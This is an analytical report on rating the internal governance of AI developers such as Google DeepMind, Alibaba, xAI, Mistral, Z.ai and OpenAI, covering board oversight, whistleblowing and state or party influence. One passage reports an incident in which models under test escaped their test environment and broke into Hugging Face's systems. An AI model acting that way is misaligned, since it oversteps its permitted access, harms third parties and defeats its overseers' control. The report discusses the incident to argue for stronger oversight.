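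If raters applied this rule mechanically, though, they would always score the group's top company, because a parent can override almost anything its subsidiary does. The rule works better if the rater looks for the lowest level at which somebody actually decides on both training and release. For Google DeepMind that level is Google, which puts Gemini into its search engine and other products. If the 2021 talks had succeeded, it might have been DeepMind. For Alibaba Cloud the group is the better choice, because one person has run both and the group's security team shares the safety work. xAI's framework suggests that the subsidiary decides, but Musk runs SpaceX and controls its board, so a rater should score SpaceX's board for oversight and xAI's framework as the unit's operating policy. The grade can still carry the unit's name, as long as the rater states which entity each piece of evidence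 describes.

The rule on coverage concerns what a policy protects, so the policy need not use the words "artificial intelligence". A promise to protect anyone who reports a serious danger to the public would cover reports about a dangerous model, but a promise to protect only those who report breaches of law or company policy might not, because releasing a dangerous model is often legal.

Google does best here. Its code covers employees and the extended workforce, and it described protections specific to AI in its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Alibaba's code bans retaliation but was not written with AI in mind. SpaceX's code applies to employees of "the Company", defined as Space Exploration Technologies Corp., and its reporting procedures do not mention subsidiaries or AI. An engineer employed by xAI LLC who reported a breach of the safety framework would be protected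 by the code only if it covered xAI's staff and the framework counted as a SpaceX policy, and both are in doubt.

The rule is slightly too strict. For example, it would deny Alibaba Cloud all credit for a ban on retaliation that may well protect its staff when they report fraud. Raters could instead require a policy to cover the unit's staff for every whistleblowing item, but to cover AI risks only for items about safety reports.

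The rule on revocable powers covers arrangements that work today but depend on the parent's goodwill. Google DeepMind's framework no longer names the councils that review dangerous capabilities. Alibaba offered its cloud business independence and withdrew the offer within eight months. xAI reserves the right to change its framework as it learns more, and it is no longer a benefit corporation.

A revocable power still deserves credit, since most decisions never reach the parent. But the rater should note who can revoke it, whether anyone else must agree, and whether the public would find out. A safety council that Google could abolish by internal memo is weaker than one with the same powers that Google could abolish only after giving six months' public notice.

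| Rule | Google DeepMind | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity that controls training and release | Google, under Alphabet's board | Alibaba Group | SpaceX's board for oversight, xAI for its framework |
| Group policy covers staff and AI risks | Yes, though the AI protections are unpublished | Staff probably, AI risks not shown | Unclear on both |
| Powers the parent can revoke | Councils' role in reviewing releases | The cloud business's separate management | The framework's condition for release |

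### One reporting channel for a whole group

European law raises the same problem for reporting channels. The EU Whistleblowing Directive requires every private legal entity with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel. Entities with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports. The directive also lets an outside party run a channel on an employer's behalf. Many corporate groups already had a single central channel when the directive passed, and wanted to know whether it would meet the requirement for their larger subsidiaries.

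In June 2021, the European Commission took the view that each subsidiary with at least 250 workers needs its own reporting channel and its own capacity to investigate, and that a parent company does not count as an outside party. A group may also keep a central channel, but workers must be free to choose between it and the local one. A smaller subsidiary may use its parent's investigators, but it must tell staff so and let them insist on a local investigation. The Commission wanted channels to be close to the people who use them, and feared that having to report to a distant head office would discourage them.

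Germany's 2023 whistleblower law, by contrast, allows a third party to run an employer's reporting channel, and the government's explanatory notes accept that this can be another company in the same group, whatever the subsidiary's size. The subsidiary remains responsible for stopping any wrongdoing that a report reveals. Business associations had argued that a central office has more expertise and can more easily spot problems that affect several subsidiaries.

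Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the directive's meaning. Until it does, a German subsidiary can follow German law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The same central reporting channel could therefore be lawful in Germany but inadequate in a country that follows the Commission's interpretation, so a rater should check the national law before recording a breach. The directive does not apply to Google DeepMind's London staff, because Britain has left the EU.

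The Commission's reasoning also fits AI developers imperfectly. Suppose an engineer believes that the head of an AI unit is hiding a bad test result before a launch. A channel inside the unit is easy to reach, but the people who run it may report to him. A central office is more independent of him and has better access to someone who can overrule him, but its investigators may not understand the test. If the complaint is instead about pressure from the parent to launch, the unit's channel is the more independent one. The best arrangement lets staff choose between the two channels and makes technical experts available to whoever investigates. It deserves full credit wherever the company is based. A central channel alone deserves partial credit if staff in the unit know about it and can use it.

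### What a conglomerate adds and what it dilutes

Large listed groups have audit committees, compliance lawyers and internal investigators that a startup may lack for years. American rules require a listed company's audit committee to have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting. xAI's staff may have gained an outside hotline because SpaceX went public. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud earned better governance grades than Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, probably partly because their parents had published codes that could be scored.

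But these functions exist mainly to protect investors and are strongest on the problems investors worry about. SpaceX sends complaints about accounting and securities law through special audit committee procedures, but its code has no equivalent for a complaint about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

The effect on disclosure is mixed. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a complaint by SOC Investment Group that the filing left out Musk's remark that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. Such facts are easy to leave out of a prospectus that also has to cover rockets and satellites. But xAI published no prospectus when it was independent.

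A parent also changes the incentives. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability, points out that the merger brought xAI's litigation and regulatory risks into SpaceX, which gives SpaceX's directors a financial reason to pay attention to them. A rich parent can also afford to delay a model, whereas a startup might run out of money. But the parent may want growth more than caution. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced an xAI share award to Musk with one that has no safety condition and pays out when the company reaches certain market values and builds data centres in space with very large computing capacity.

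On balance, a rater should give a unit credit for its group's hotline, investigators and protection from retaliation wherever these cover its staff. The unit should get credit for the group's board oversight only if the parent shows that its directors are told about AI risks, because an audit committee that is good at catching fraud may never hear about a dangerous model. Evidence could include a committee charter that mentions AI risks or a record of the board discussing a release. Conglomerates can document such arrangements, as Microsoft does in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has separate sections on deployment decisions and on oversight and reporting channels.

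## Scoring board oversight under different company laws

Once a rater has chosen the legal entity, the board oversight score depends on whether a well-informed body independent of management can stop or delay a release.

The power to delay matters because a board's usual remedy, replacing the managers, is slow and drastic. Suppose directors learn on Monday that a model due for release on Thursday has failed a safety test. Few boards would dismiss a chief executive over one disputed result, but many might postpone the release for two weeks to repeat the test. A rater should therefore look for a right to approve or postpone particular decisions as well as a right to hire and fire managers. Different countries give these rights to different bodies.

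### American boards and their committees

An American board can order managers to hold back a model, because managers get their authority from the board. The practical difficulty is making sure directors hear about the release and treat it as their decision. Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, and Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee. Stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee, but no American law requires a committee on AI safety.

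Delaware's courts expect directors to monitor their company's most serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The state's supreme court let the case proceed because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI developer might face a similar claim if they never discussed dangerous capabilities. But the duty mainly concerns compliance with the law, and directors can usually satisfy it by setting up a reasonable reporting system, even if they later approve a risky release.

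When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four initial members. Altman left the committee later that year. The agreement under which California let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 sets out the committee's present powers.

A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). A contract effectively gives the committee a right of approval over the company's safety decisions. In these decisions, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and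 must receive the information directors regularly get.

There is also some evidence that the committee has used its power. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter declined to say whether it had ever held back a model, but he later testified about this in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed models on other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. Few developers can offer evidence this good, although the public doesn't know why the committee wanted the delays.

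An incident in 2026 raised doubts about what the committee is told. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests could continue. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The harm also happened before any release, so a body that could only block releases could not have prevented it. Raters should give more credit to a body that can also pause training and internal testing.

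The committee's resources and independence are uncertain too. Its members work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that it has its own staff. When the campaign reviewed the arrangement, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a requirement that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, not be on the company's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, which would help meet that requirement if he stays off the company's board.

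Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't easily do this while the committee's proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could help by publishing how many delays the committee requests each year and the general reason for each.

Raters also need to check the date of their evidence. The index used an April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, which predates the restructuring. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was replacing that version.

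Anthropic's policy gives its board a narrower right. According to the Future of Life Institute, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the company's risk reports and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk competitors already create. This limits the executives' use of one tempting argument but leaves most decisions to them.

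Meta's framework leaves even more to executives. The Chief AI Officer oversees the evaluation process and approves releases, with support from a Director of Alignment and Risk. The board oversees compliance with product and regulatory requirements, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the framework specifies no board power over deployment decisions. Meta's directors could still use their general legal authority to order a delay, but the framework, as the institute describes it, does not require anyone to bring them a worrying test result.

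Meta has had a stronger board committee for privacy. When the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, settled a privacy case with the company in 2019, it required a committee of independent directors whom Mark Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. Meta could protect a committee on dangerous AI capabilities in the same way, even though Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

### Chinese supervisory boards and audit committees

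Chinese companies have traditionally had a supervisory board alongside the board of directors. Directors and senior managers cannot serve on it, and employees' representatives must fill at least a third of its seats. The supervisors can inspect the company's finances, question directors at board meetings, investigate irregularities and demand that managers correct conduct that harms the company. They can also propose that shareholders dismiss a director. But they do not appoint the managers, and they have no general legal veto over business decisions. Scholars have often described these boards as weak, partly because employees who serve on them may be junior to the people they supervise.

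The revised Company Law lets a company do without a supervisory board if it gives the same powers to an audit committee of directors. In a joint-stock company, the form that listed companies use, the committee needs at least three members. More than half of them must hold no other post in the company and have no ties that could affect their judgement.

The change has advantages and disadvantages for safety. Members of an audit committee vote on the board's decisions, whereas supervisors could only object to them, but members may have to review decisions they supported. Employees lose their guaranteed third of the supervisors' seats, although a company with 300 or more staff must then have at least one employee representative on its board of directors.

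Smaller private companies in China can have a single supervisor instead of a supervisory board, or no supervisor if every shareholder agrees. Raters therefore can't assume that a firm like DeepSeek has a supervisory board, but they can look up its directors and any supervisors in the country's online company register.

Z.ai provides much more information because it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) describes a board of three executive, three non-executive and three independent non-executive directors. Its audit committee exercises the powers of a supervisory board. Two other committees handle pay and nominations, and a fourth, the ESG and Strategy Committee, consists of three directors. The board met 15 times in 2025 and considered 79 proposals.

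The Stock Exchange of Hong Kong's *Corporate Governance Guide for Boards and Directors* (2026) explains that a listed company needs at least three independent directors, who must make up at least a third of the board. A board of nine therefore needs at least three. The exchange does not count other non-executive directors as independent, even though they are not managers. An independent director must chair the audit committee.

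Under the exchange's rules, managers should also give every director timely information, and any director can ask for more. The board sets the company's tolerance for risk and must review its internal controls at least once a year. These rules could support serious oversight of AI, but they were written for companies of every kind, so they do not call for directors to examine whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

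None of Z.ai's four board committees has a stated mandate to oversee dangerous capabilities. The audit committee's listed duties concern financial reports, accounting policies, internal controls and outside auditors. The ESG and Strategy Committee comes closer, because it monitors material ESG risks and the company counts AI security among its material topics. But its three directors also advise on strategic plans, major investments and fundraising, so they have to weigh safety against growth. Z.ai also has an ethics committee that reviews models before release, but it is not a board committee.

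The index's oversight entry for Z.ai includes none of this, although the company's board approved the ESG report on 27 March 2026, more than two months before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. The report would not have earned Z.ai a high score, but it would have shown reviewers that its board has independent directors and what they are supposed to oversee.

### German two-tier boards

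In a German stock corporation, nobody can sit on both the management board and the supervisory board. The managers must report regularly to the supervisory board, which can demand further reports at any time. The supervisory board appoints managers for up to five years but can dismiss them early only for good cause, such as a serious breach of duty, so dismissal is a poor way to stop a model release.

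The supervisory board's power to refuse consent to certain transactions is more useful. The board cannot run the company itself, but the law requires either the articles of association (the company's founding rules) or the board to list types of transaction that need the board's consent. Companies typically list large acquisitions and loans, and an AI developer could add the release of any model above a certain level of capability. If the board refused consent, the managers could appeal to the shareholders, who would need three-quarters of the votes cast to override it.

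In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 staff, and half in those with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has an extra vote to break ties. Employee members do not owe their seats to management, and colleagues may tell them about problems that never reach a formal report. But they may know little about AI risks, and their colleagues' jobs could depend on a model's release.

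Being based in Germany does not guarantee any of this. Many German startups are private limited companies, which generally need a supervisory board only when they have more than 500 employees. Until then, the shareholders can appoint, dismiss and instruct the managers directly.

### Mistral and the French simplified company

Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), or simplified joint-stock company. French startups like this form because the law leaves most of its organisation to the articles of association. An SAS must have a president, who represents it in dealings with outsiders, and its shareholders must decide certain matters together, such as mergers and the approval of annual accounts. An SAS does not need a board of directors or a supervisory board. The articles can create either, or a committee with any name, and can decide who may dismiss the president.

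An SAS can therefore have very strong oversight or almost none. For example, its articles could forbid the president from releasing a model without a committee's consent. A president who broke this rule would be accountable to the company, but a contract he had signed with an outside customer would normally remain valid.

Mistral's chief executive is Arthur Mensch, who founded the company with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. In September 2025 the chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11% and a seat for its finance chief on Mistral's strategic committee. ASML described the role as advisory. Other shareholders include the founders, the venture capital firms General Catalyst, Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, the chipmaker Nvidia and Bpifrance, a French state investment bank. Mistral has not published a full breakdown of their holdings or votes.

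Outsiders can learn some of the rest from public registers. France's national business register names a company's president and provides free copies of its articles and many shareholder decisions. It also provides annual accounts, unless the company is allowed to keep them confidential. Mistral's articles are therefore the best place to check whether its strategic committee can block any decision.

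The register does not list an SAS's current shareholders, and agreements between investors usually stay private. These agreements often give investors a veto over matters such as issuing new shares or selling the company, but they seldom concern safety. A separate register records people who own or control more than a quarter of a company. Since 2024, only people with a legitimate interest, such as some journalists and campaigners, have been able to consult it.

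These details could change if Mistral goes public. An SAS cannot list its shares on a stock exchange, so the company would first have to adopt another legal form, probably one that requires a board.

### Assigning oversight by role

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has to work for all these structures. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and assigns four roles instead of prescribing one kind of board.

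| Role | Job | Who can fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the company's whole system for managing serious risks | A board committee acting in a supervisory capacity, or other suitable independent bodies |
| Ownership | Manage the risks from particular models and respond to incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Assess risks and check how the company manages them | At least one executive who does not also run research or products |
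| Assurance | Tell the overseers whether the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The oversight role could go to a German supervisory board, a committee of outside directors in Delaware, Z.ai's audit committee or a committee created by an SAS's articles. Smaller companies may give it to one board member.

Under the code, developers also promise to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. Another measure covers risk culture, meaning the habits and incentives that affect how staff treat danger. The Future of Life Institute's summary mentions leaders who make safety a priority, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and reporting channels that staff can use without retaliation.

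This is a good model for wording a rating item. It separates the people who build a model from those who monitor its risks, and it does not favor companies that use American titles. It also reveals a weakness at Meta, where the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the executive who approves releases. Meta declined to sign the code, so this weakness is not a breach of it.

However, the code is weakest on the overseers' power. It requires developers to base the decision to proceed on whether the risks are acceptable, but it does not require that the overseers be able to stop a release. It also does not fully define a "suitable" independent body, so a company could try to give the role to a council of its own senior staff. California's frontier AI law is looser still, because it requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices but lets them choose the body.

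A rating item could keep the code's roles and add the missing power:

*Which body outside day-to-day management oversees serious risks from the company's models? What must it see before a release, who can remove its members, and can it stop or delay the release without management's agreement?*

Mistral has signed the code, which commits it to assigning these roles but doesn't show who holds them. A signatory must show its framework to the EU's AI Office but may only have to publish a summary, and sometimes not even that. Regulators may therefore know more about Mistral's oversight than raters do. Mistral could resolve this by publicly naming the responsible body.

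### A ladder for scoring oversight

Raters can turn the item into a six-level scale. A company gets the highest level whose condition it meets, as long as it also meets the conditions for all lower levels.

| Level | What the company can show |
|---|---|
| 0 | No named body outside management, or only one that advises managers |
| 1 | A board or similar body with general legal powers over managers |
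| 2 | A written duty for that body, or one of its committees, to oversee serious AI risks |
| 3 | A right for the overseers to see safety results before a release, and a majority who are independent of management |
| 4 | A written power to stop or delay a release without management's agreement |
| 5 | A documented case in which the overseers used this power and managers complied |

Z.ai scores 1. Its directors have real legal powers, and its audit committee has an independent chair, but no committee has a written duty to oversee dangerous capabilities. The company could reach level 2 by adding that duty to the audit committee's terms of reference. The ESG and Strategy Committee would be a worse choice because it helps plan growth.

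Mistral provisionally scores 0. The public description of ASML's seat on its strategic committee suggests that the committee is advisory, and French law does not guarantee it any powers. Mistral would score 1 if its articles let the committee overrule or dismiss the president. A rater should check the articles before publishing the score and record "not shown" if they are unclear.

Meta also scores 1, because its AI framework describes the board's duty as overseeing compliance, and a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. A generous rater might award 2 because the framework mentions the board at all. Meta's better grades than Z.ai's in the index must therefore rest on other evidence, such as its published framework, and not on stronger board oversight.

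OpenAI reaches at least 4 through its agreement with California. Kolter's testimony supports a 5, but a cautious rater might wait until OpenAI discloses which releases the committee delayed and what it knew before the Hugging Face incident. A German developer could also reach 4 if its supervisory board had to consent to major releases, saw the safety results before deciding, and had a majority of members independent of management.

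## Judging party committees and state investors

The oversight ladder covers bodies that get their powers from company law, a company's own rules or a contract, but governments and ruling parties can also affect a release. The Chinese Communist Party has organisations inside most large Chinese companies, and public bodies in several countries own shares in AI developers or can order them to withdraw a model. Raters have to decide whether such influence counts as oversight and whether it should ever count against a company.

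### What Chinese law and party rules require

Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for a Communist Party organisation in companies and requires each company to give it the "necessary conditions" for its activities. In practice this usually means meeting space, working time and some money. The article leaves the details to the party's constitution, which requires a party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full party members, according to China Daily's (2023) English text.

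That threshold is low. About one in fourteen people in China belongs to the party, so a company with a few hundred Chinese employees will almost certainly have at least three members. According to *Party branches, policy perception and corporate social responsibility*, companies in mainland China had 1.513 million party organisations by June 2021.

The Company Law applies only to companies established in China. Z.ai is one of them, as its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) confirms, and so is DeepSeek. Alibaba Group is a Cayman Islands company, so the duty falls on its Chinese subsidiaries, not on the listed parent.

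A party organisation's role depends on who owns the company. Where the state owns or controls it, Article 170 gives the party organisation "a leading role". The organisation studies and discusses significant questions about how the company operates, and supports the board and other company bodies in using their legal powers. The party constitution goes further and has party committees in state-owned firms "discuss and decide on major issues". In practice, the committee considers a major decision before the board votes on it.

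In private firms, the constitution gives party organisations looser tasks. They carry out party policy, oversee the company's compliance with the law, lead its trade union, protect the legitimate interests of everyone involved and promote the company's healthy development. None of these tasks gives them a right to approve business decisions.

Article 170 applies only where the state has control, so a minority state shareholding does not make a private firm state-owned. State-backed funds have invested in Z.ai, but a rater should check whether public bodies together control it before treating its party organisation as a decision-maker.

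### What party organisations do in practice

Party organisations have a great deal of power in state-owned firms. Zeng (2026), in *From Party Policy to Law*, argues that they have replaced boards of directors as the highest decision-making bodies in practice, regardless of the law. Zeng draws partly on interviews with lawyers who work for or advise these firms. *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics* (Beck and Brødsgaard, 2022), which uses interviews with managers and officials, also describes party dominance over decisions and senior appointments.

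The best numbers on party provisions in company charters come from Lin and Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (2021). In 2015 the party began telling state-owned firms to write its role into their charters, and in 2017 the authorities circulated model wording. Lin and Milhaupt searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen to see which had done so by the end of 2018. They read each amended charter and recorded which of ten model provisions it contained.

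About 87% of firms controlled by the central government and 91% of those controlled by local governments had amended their charters. Only 6% of private firms had, and they did so voluntarily, since the policy did not apply to them. Private firms were more likely to volunteer if they had a politically connected director or chief executive, or if the state held more of their shares.

The amendments varied greatly in substance. The table shows how often the companies that amended their charters adopted some of the provisions.

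| Provision | State-owned firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the party constitution | 99% | 97% |
| Board consults the party committee before major decisions | 74% | 37% |
| Managers consult the party committee before major decisions | 41% | 14% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 66% | 23% |
| Chairman also serves as party secretary | 34% | 5% |

Few private firms amended their charters, so only about 2% of all private firms in the sample promised that the board would consult the party committee before making decisions. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that most private firms that amended their charters were signalling loyalty and had not handed over decisions. Even among state-owned firms, about a third made no such promise.

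Outside shareholders sometimes slowed the campaign. In January 2017, an amendment at Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-owned firm, failed to win the required two-thirds of shareholders' votes. The authorities paused amendments at firms where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares. That May, the company's shareholders passed the proposal almost unanimously.

The study has several limits for rating AI developers. It covers only the contents of charters, and a party committee may have more or less influence than its company's charter suggests. It also leaves out companies like Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, because none was listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen during those years. Its data end in 2018, but the party leadership did not call on private firms to take part until late 2019, and by 2022 almost half of listed private firms had party provisions in their charters.

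Many of these later amendments may mean little. CVTE, an electronics manufacturer in Guangzhou, added a passage in 2022 that largely repeats its duties under the Company Law. Its party organisation is much more substantial than that passage suggests. About 1,700 of its 6,000 employees are party members, and they elect the party secretary, who is also the company's chief strategic resources officer. But neither the chief executive nor any director sits on the party committee.

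NetEase, a large internet company, has a similar arrangement, in which the party secretary is one of twelve vice presidents. Its director of public affairs says the committee has no influence on commercial decisions. But during two national party congresses, a team guided by the committee checked the company's news and advertising and made more than 200 suggestions. Ma's *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* describes this kind of party work as a way to influence internet companies less openly than formal rules do.

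These examples suggest that a private AI developer probably has a party organisation, which probably includes some managers and may well care about what the company's chatbot tells users about politics. The company would have to say whether the organisation also ever examines a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

### Do political ties make companies safer?

Researchers have not yet tested whether party organisations make AI developers more careful. The closest evidence is on workplace safety, and it is mixed.

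Long and Yang (2022), in *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance*, studied private firms using a 2006 national survey. Firms that choose to have a party committee may differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore used the three-member rule, which requires a firm with three party members to form a party organisation. Such a firm should otherwise be much like one with two members, so any sudden difference at that point is probably due to the organisation. Long and Yang found that party committees improved pensions, unemployment insurance and workplace safety.

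Trade unions may be part of the reason, since party organisations lead them. *Unions and workplace safety investment in Chinese private enterprises* links unions to higher spending on safety, partly because they press for formal contracts and give employees more say in how the company is run. Long and Yang see party committees as a substitute for otherwise weak labour protections, which makes the committees a functional equivalent in that one area.

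Political connections can also have the opposite effect. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) examined listed Chinese industrial firms with a senior executive who had held a high government post. These firms had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees between 2008 and 2013, compared with 0.024 at other firms, according to NBER's summary of the research, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. In the researchers' preferred analysis, the connected firms' death rate was still two to three times that of other firms.

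The pattern of inspections suggests why. Connected firms had fewer reported safety violations than other firms in years without a fatal accident, but the difference disappeared in years with one. Most likely, inspectors overlooked problems at connected firms until somebody died.

The two studies are compatible, because a party committee among workers is very different from a former official among the executives. Fisman and Wang also found that the link between political connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion, which helps to explain both results. Political influence seems to protect people when someone's career depends on their safety, and to endanger them when officials have more to gain by ignoring the danger.

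A rater should therefore look for a safety mandate before giving credit for a powerful political body. The rater should also be cautious about AI, because officials can count workplace deaths every year and set targets for them, but have no similar count for catastrophes that a model might cause in future. As a result, even a well-meaning official may gain more from a developer's growth than from its restraint.

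### Four channels of state influence

A state can influence a company through at least four channels, which give the state different powers, but raters often refer to "state influence" as if it were one thing.

A party organisation works inside the company through its members and the jobs they hold there. An ordinary state shareholding gives a public body the same rights as any other investor with the same shares. The shareholding may be large enough to control the board or too small to matter.

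A special management share, often called a golden share, is a small stake with extra rights, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. Foreign Affairs' *China's Private Sector Pivot* (2026) describes golden shares and party organisations as tools for keeping private firms in line with national goals. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and one of its three board seats. Britain also kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s, and the United States acquired one in U.S. Steel in 2025.

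The last channel, regulatory power, requires no shares or presence inside the company. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted what would have been the world's largest stock market listing at the time, by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. They later fined Ant and other technology companies billions of dollars, as Foreign Affairs recounts. No investor or party committee in the private sector has shown comparable power.

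The table sets out what is known about the three Chinese developers for each channel, and where a rater should look for the rest.

| Channel | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisation | Required if it has three party members; ask what it reviews | Required if it has three party members; ask what it reviews | Has a party committee; ask whether it covers the Qwen team |
| Ordinary state shareholding | Yes, through several state-backed funds | Check the company register | Check the annual report |
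| Special management share | Check the articles and the listing prospectus | Check the register, then ask about extra rights | Yes, in a media subsidiary |
| Regulatory power | Yes | Yes | Yes, and regulators have used it against an affiliate |

Z.ai's public investors include city government funds, such as those of Hangzhou and Chengdu. Such funds usually invest to bring jobs and industry to their cities, so they have a reason to want Z.ai to grow quickly. However, a fund with a small stake may have little say.

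In January 2023, a company linked to China's internet regulator took a 1% special management share in Guangzhou Lujiao, which belongs to Alibaba's media business. The stake is evidence that the state wanted influence over online content, but not that it has any power over Qwen, which a different part of the group develops. A rater scoring Alibaba Group would still need to show that the share's extra rights cover model releases.

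The company register is more useful for DeepSeek than for the other two. The Company Law requires the register to name every shareholder of a limited liability company, the form DeepSeek uses, and companies must publish changes in their shareholdings. A direct state investor would therefore appear there, even with a 1% stake. Rights attached to the shares might not appear, and a public fund that invested through another company would be harder to spot. Journalists also reported a less formal kind of influence in March 2025, when they wrote that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors who wanted to meet its leaders.

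Raters can use American filings to help assess Alibaba. For a time, the United States required certain foreign companies to disclose whether governments owned their shares, whether Communist Party officials sat on their boards and whether their charters contained party provisions. NetEase accurately answered no to the last two questions in its annual report for 2022, but a rater who relied on the filing alone would have missed its party committee, which had 22 branches.

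### State power in France and the United States

Governments outside China use some of the same channels. Bpifrance's minority stake in Mistral, for example, is an ordinary state shareholding. A rater who marked Z.ai down because city funds own some of its shares would have to mark Mistral down too.

The European Commission probably has more power over Mistral's releases than Bpifrance does. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. France can also block some foreign takeovers of companies that work on AI, and neither power depends on owning shares.

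The clearest example of a government stopping a model comes from the United States. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order was an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

Judged only by its effect, the department did what an oversight body is meant to do when it took a frontier model off the market that the company wanted to sell. The department was outside the company's management, owned no shares in it, and had no board seat or office there.

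But the order came after the release, and it could work only because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models, which are the files needed to run them. Once people have downloaded the weights, no government can recall every copy. For these companies, a power to suspend a model is therefore much less useful than a power to stop its release.

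This matters because their models may be just as sensitive. Z.ai told investors in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* that its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5.

The American government has also pushed for fewer restrictions. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. One part of a government may want a model off the market while another wants fewer limits on it. Before treating "the state" as a safety overseer in either country, a rater needs to ask which body acted and why.

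A Chinese developer may still find it harder than an American one to resist an order that makes its model less safe. Anthropic publicly turned down the Pentagon and kept operating. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's approach to financial regulation shortly before the authorities halted Ant's listing, and then largely disappeared from public view. Lin and Milhaupt write that all Chinese firms must keep the party's favour to grow.

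### The case for giving credit

Suppose engineers at a state-owned developer find that its new model can help attackers shut down a power grid. The party committee considers the release before the board does. Its members have a strong personal reason to delay the release, because their careers depend on higher party authorities who would be furious about a blackout. An American director with valuable shares in the company might have a weaker reason. So, the argument goes, raters who score by function should give the committee credit for what it can do, despite its unfamiliar name.

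This argument depends on the committee being separate from management, which it often is not. Among the state-owned firms that amended their charters, Lin and Milhaupt found that 58% provided for top executives to sit on the party committee, and about a third made the chairman party secretary as well. The people who want to release a model may therefore be the same people who review it. They answer to someone outside the company, which makes them more independent of its shareholders, but their review is not independent of management.

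The premise is even weaker in private firms. CVTE's party secretary has a management job below the chief executive. Someone in that position might object to a dangerous model, as any senior manager might, but has no obvious power to overrule the chief executive.

The argument also depends on the committee hearing about the danger. Prior consultation helps only if a release counts as a major decision and the papers given to the committee include the test results. A charter that requires consultation on "major issues" does not settle either point. A committee could read about a release's market prospects and approve it without learning of the danger to the power grid.

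State investors with a board seat can ask for information and vote, and those with a veto may be able to block a decision. They may also accept a delay that a venture capital fund would not, because they don't have to return money to clients within a few years. But that patience doesn't necessarily reflect concern for safety, since a city fund that wants a thriving local industry could tolerate losses and still push for quick releases.

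### The case against giving credit

The most common objection is that the party may want political control and state investors may want industrial growth. There is good evidence for both motives. Xi Jinping told executives of state-owned firms in 2016 that their first responsibility was to work for the party, and NetEase's committee focused on checking news content.

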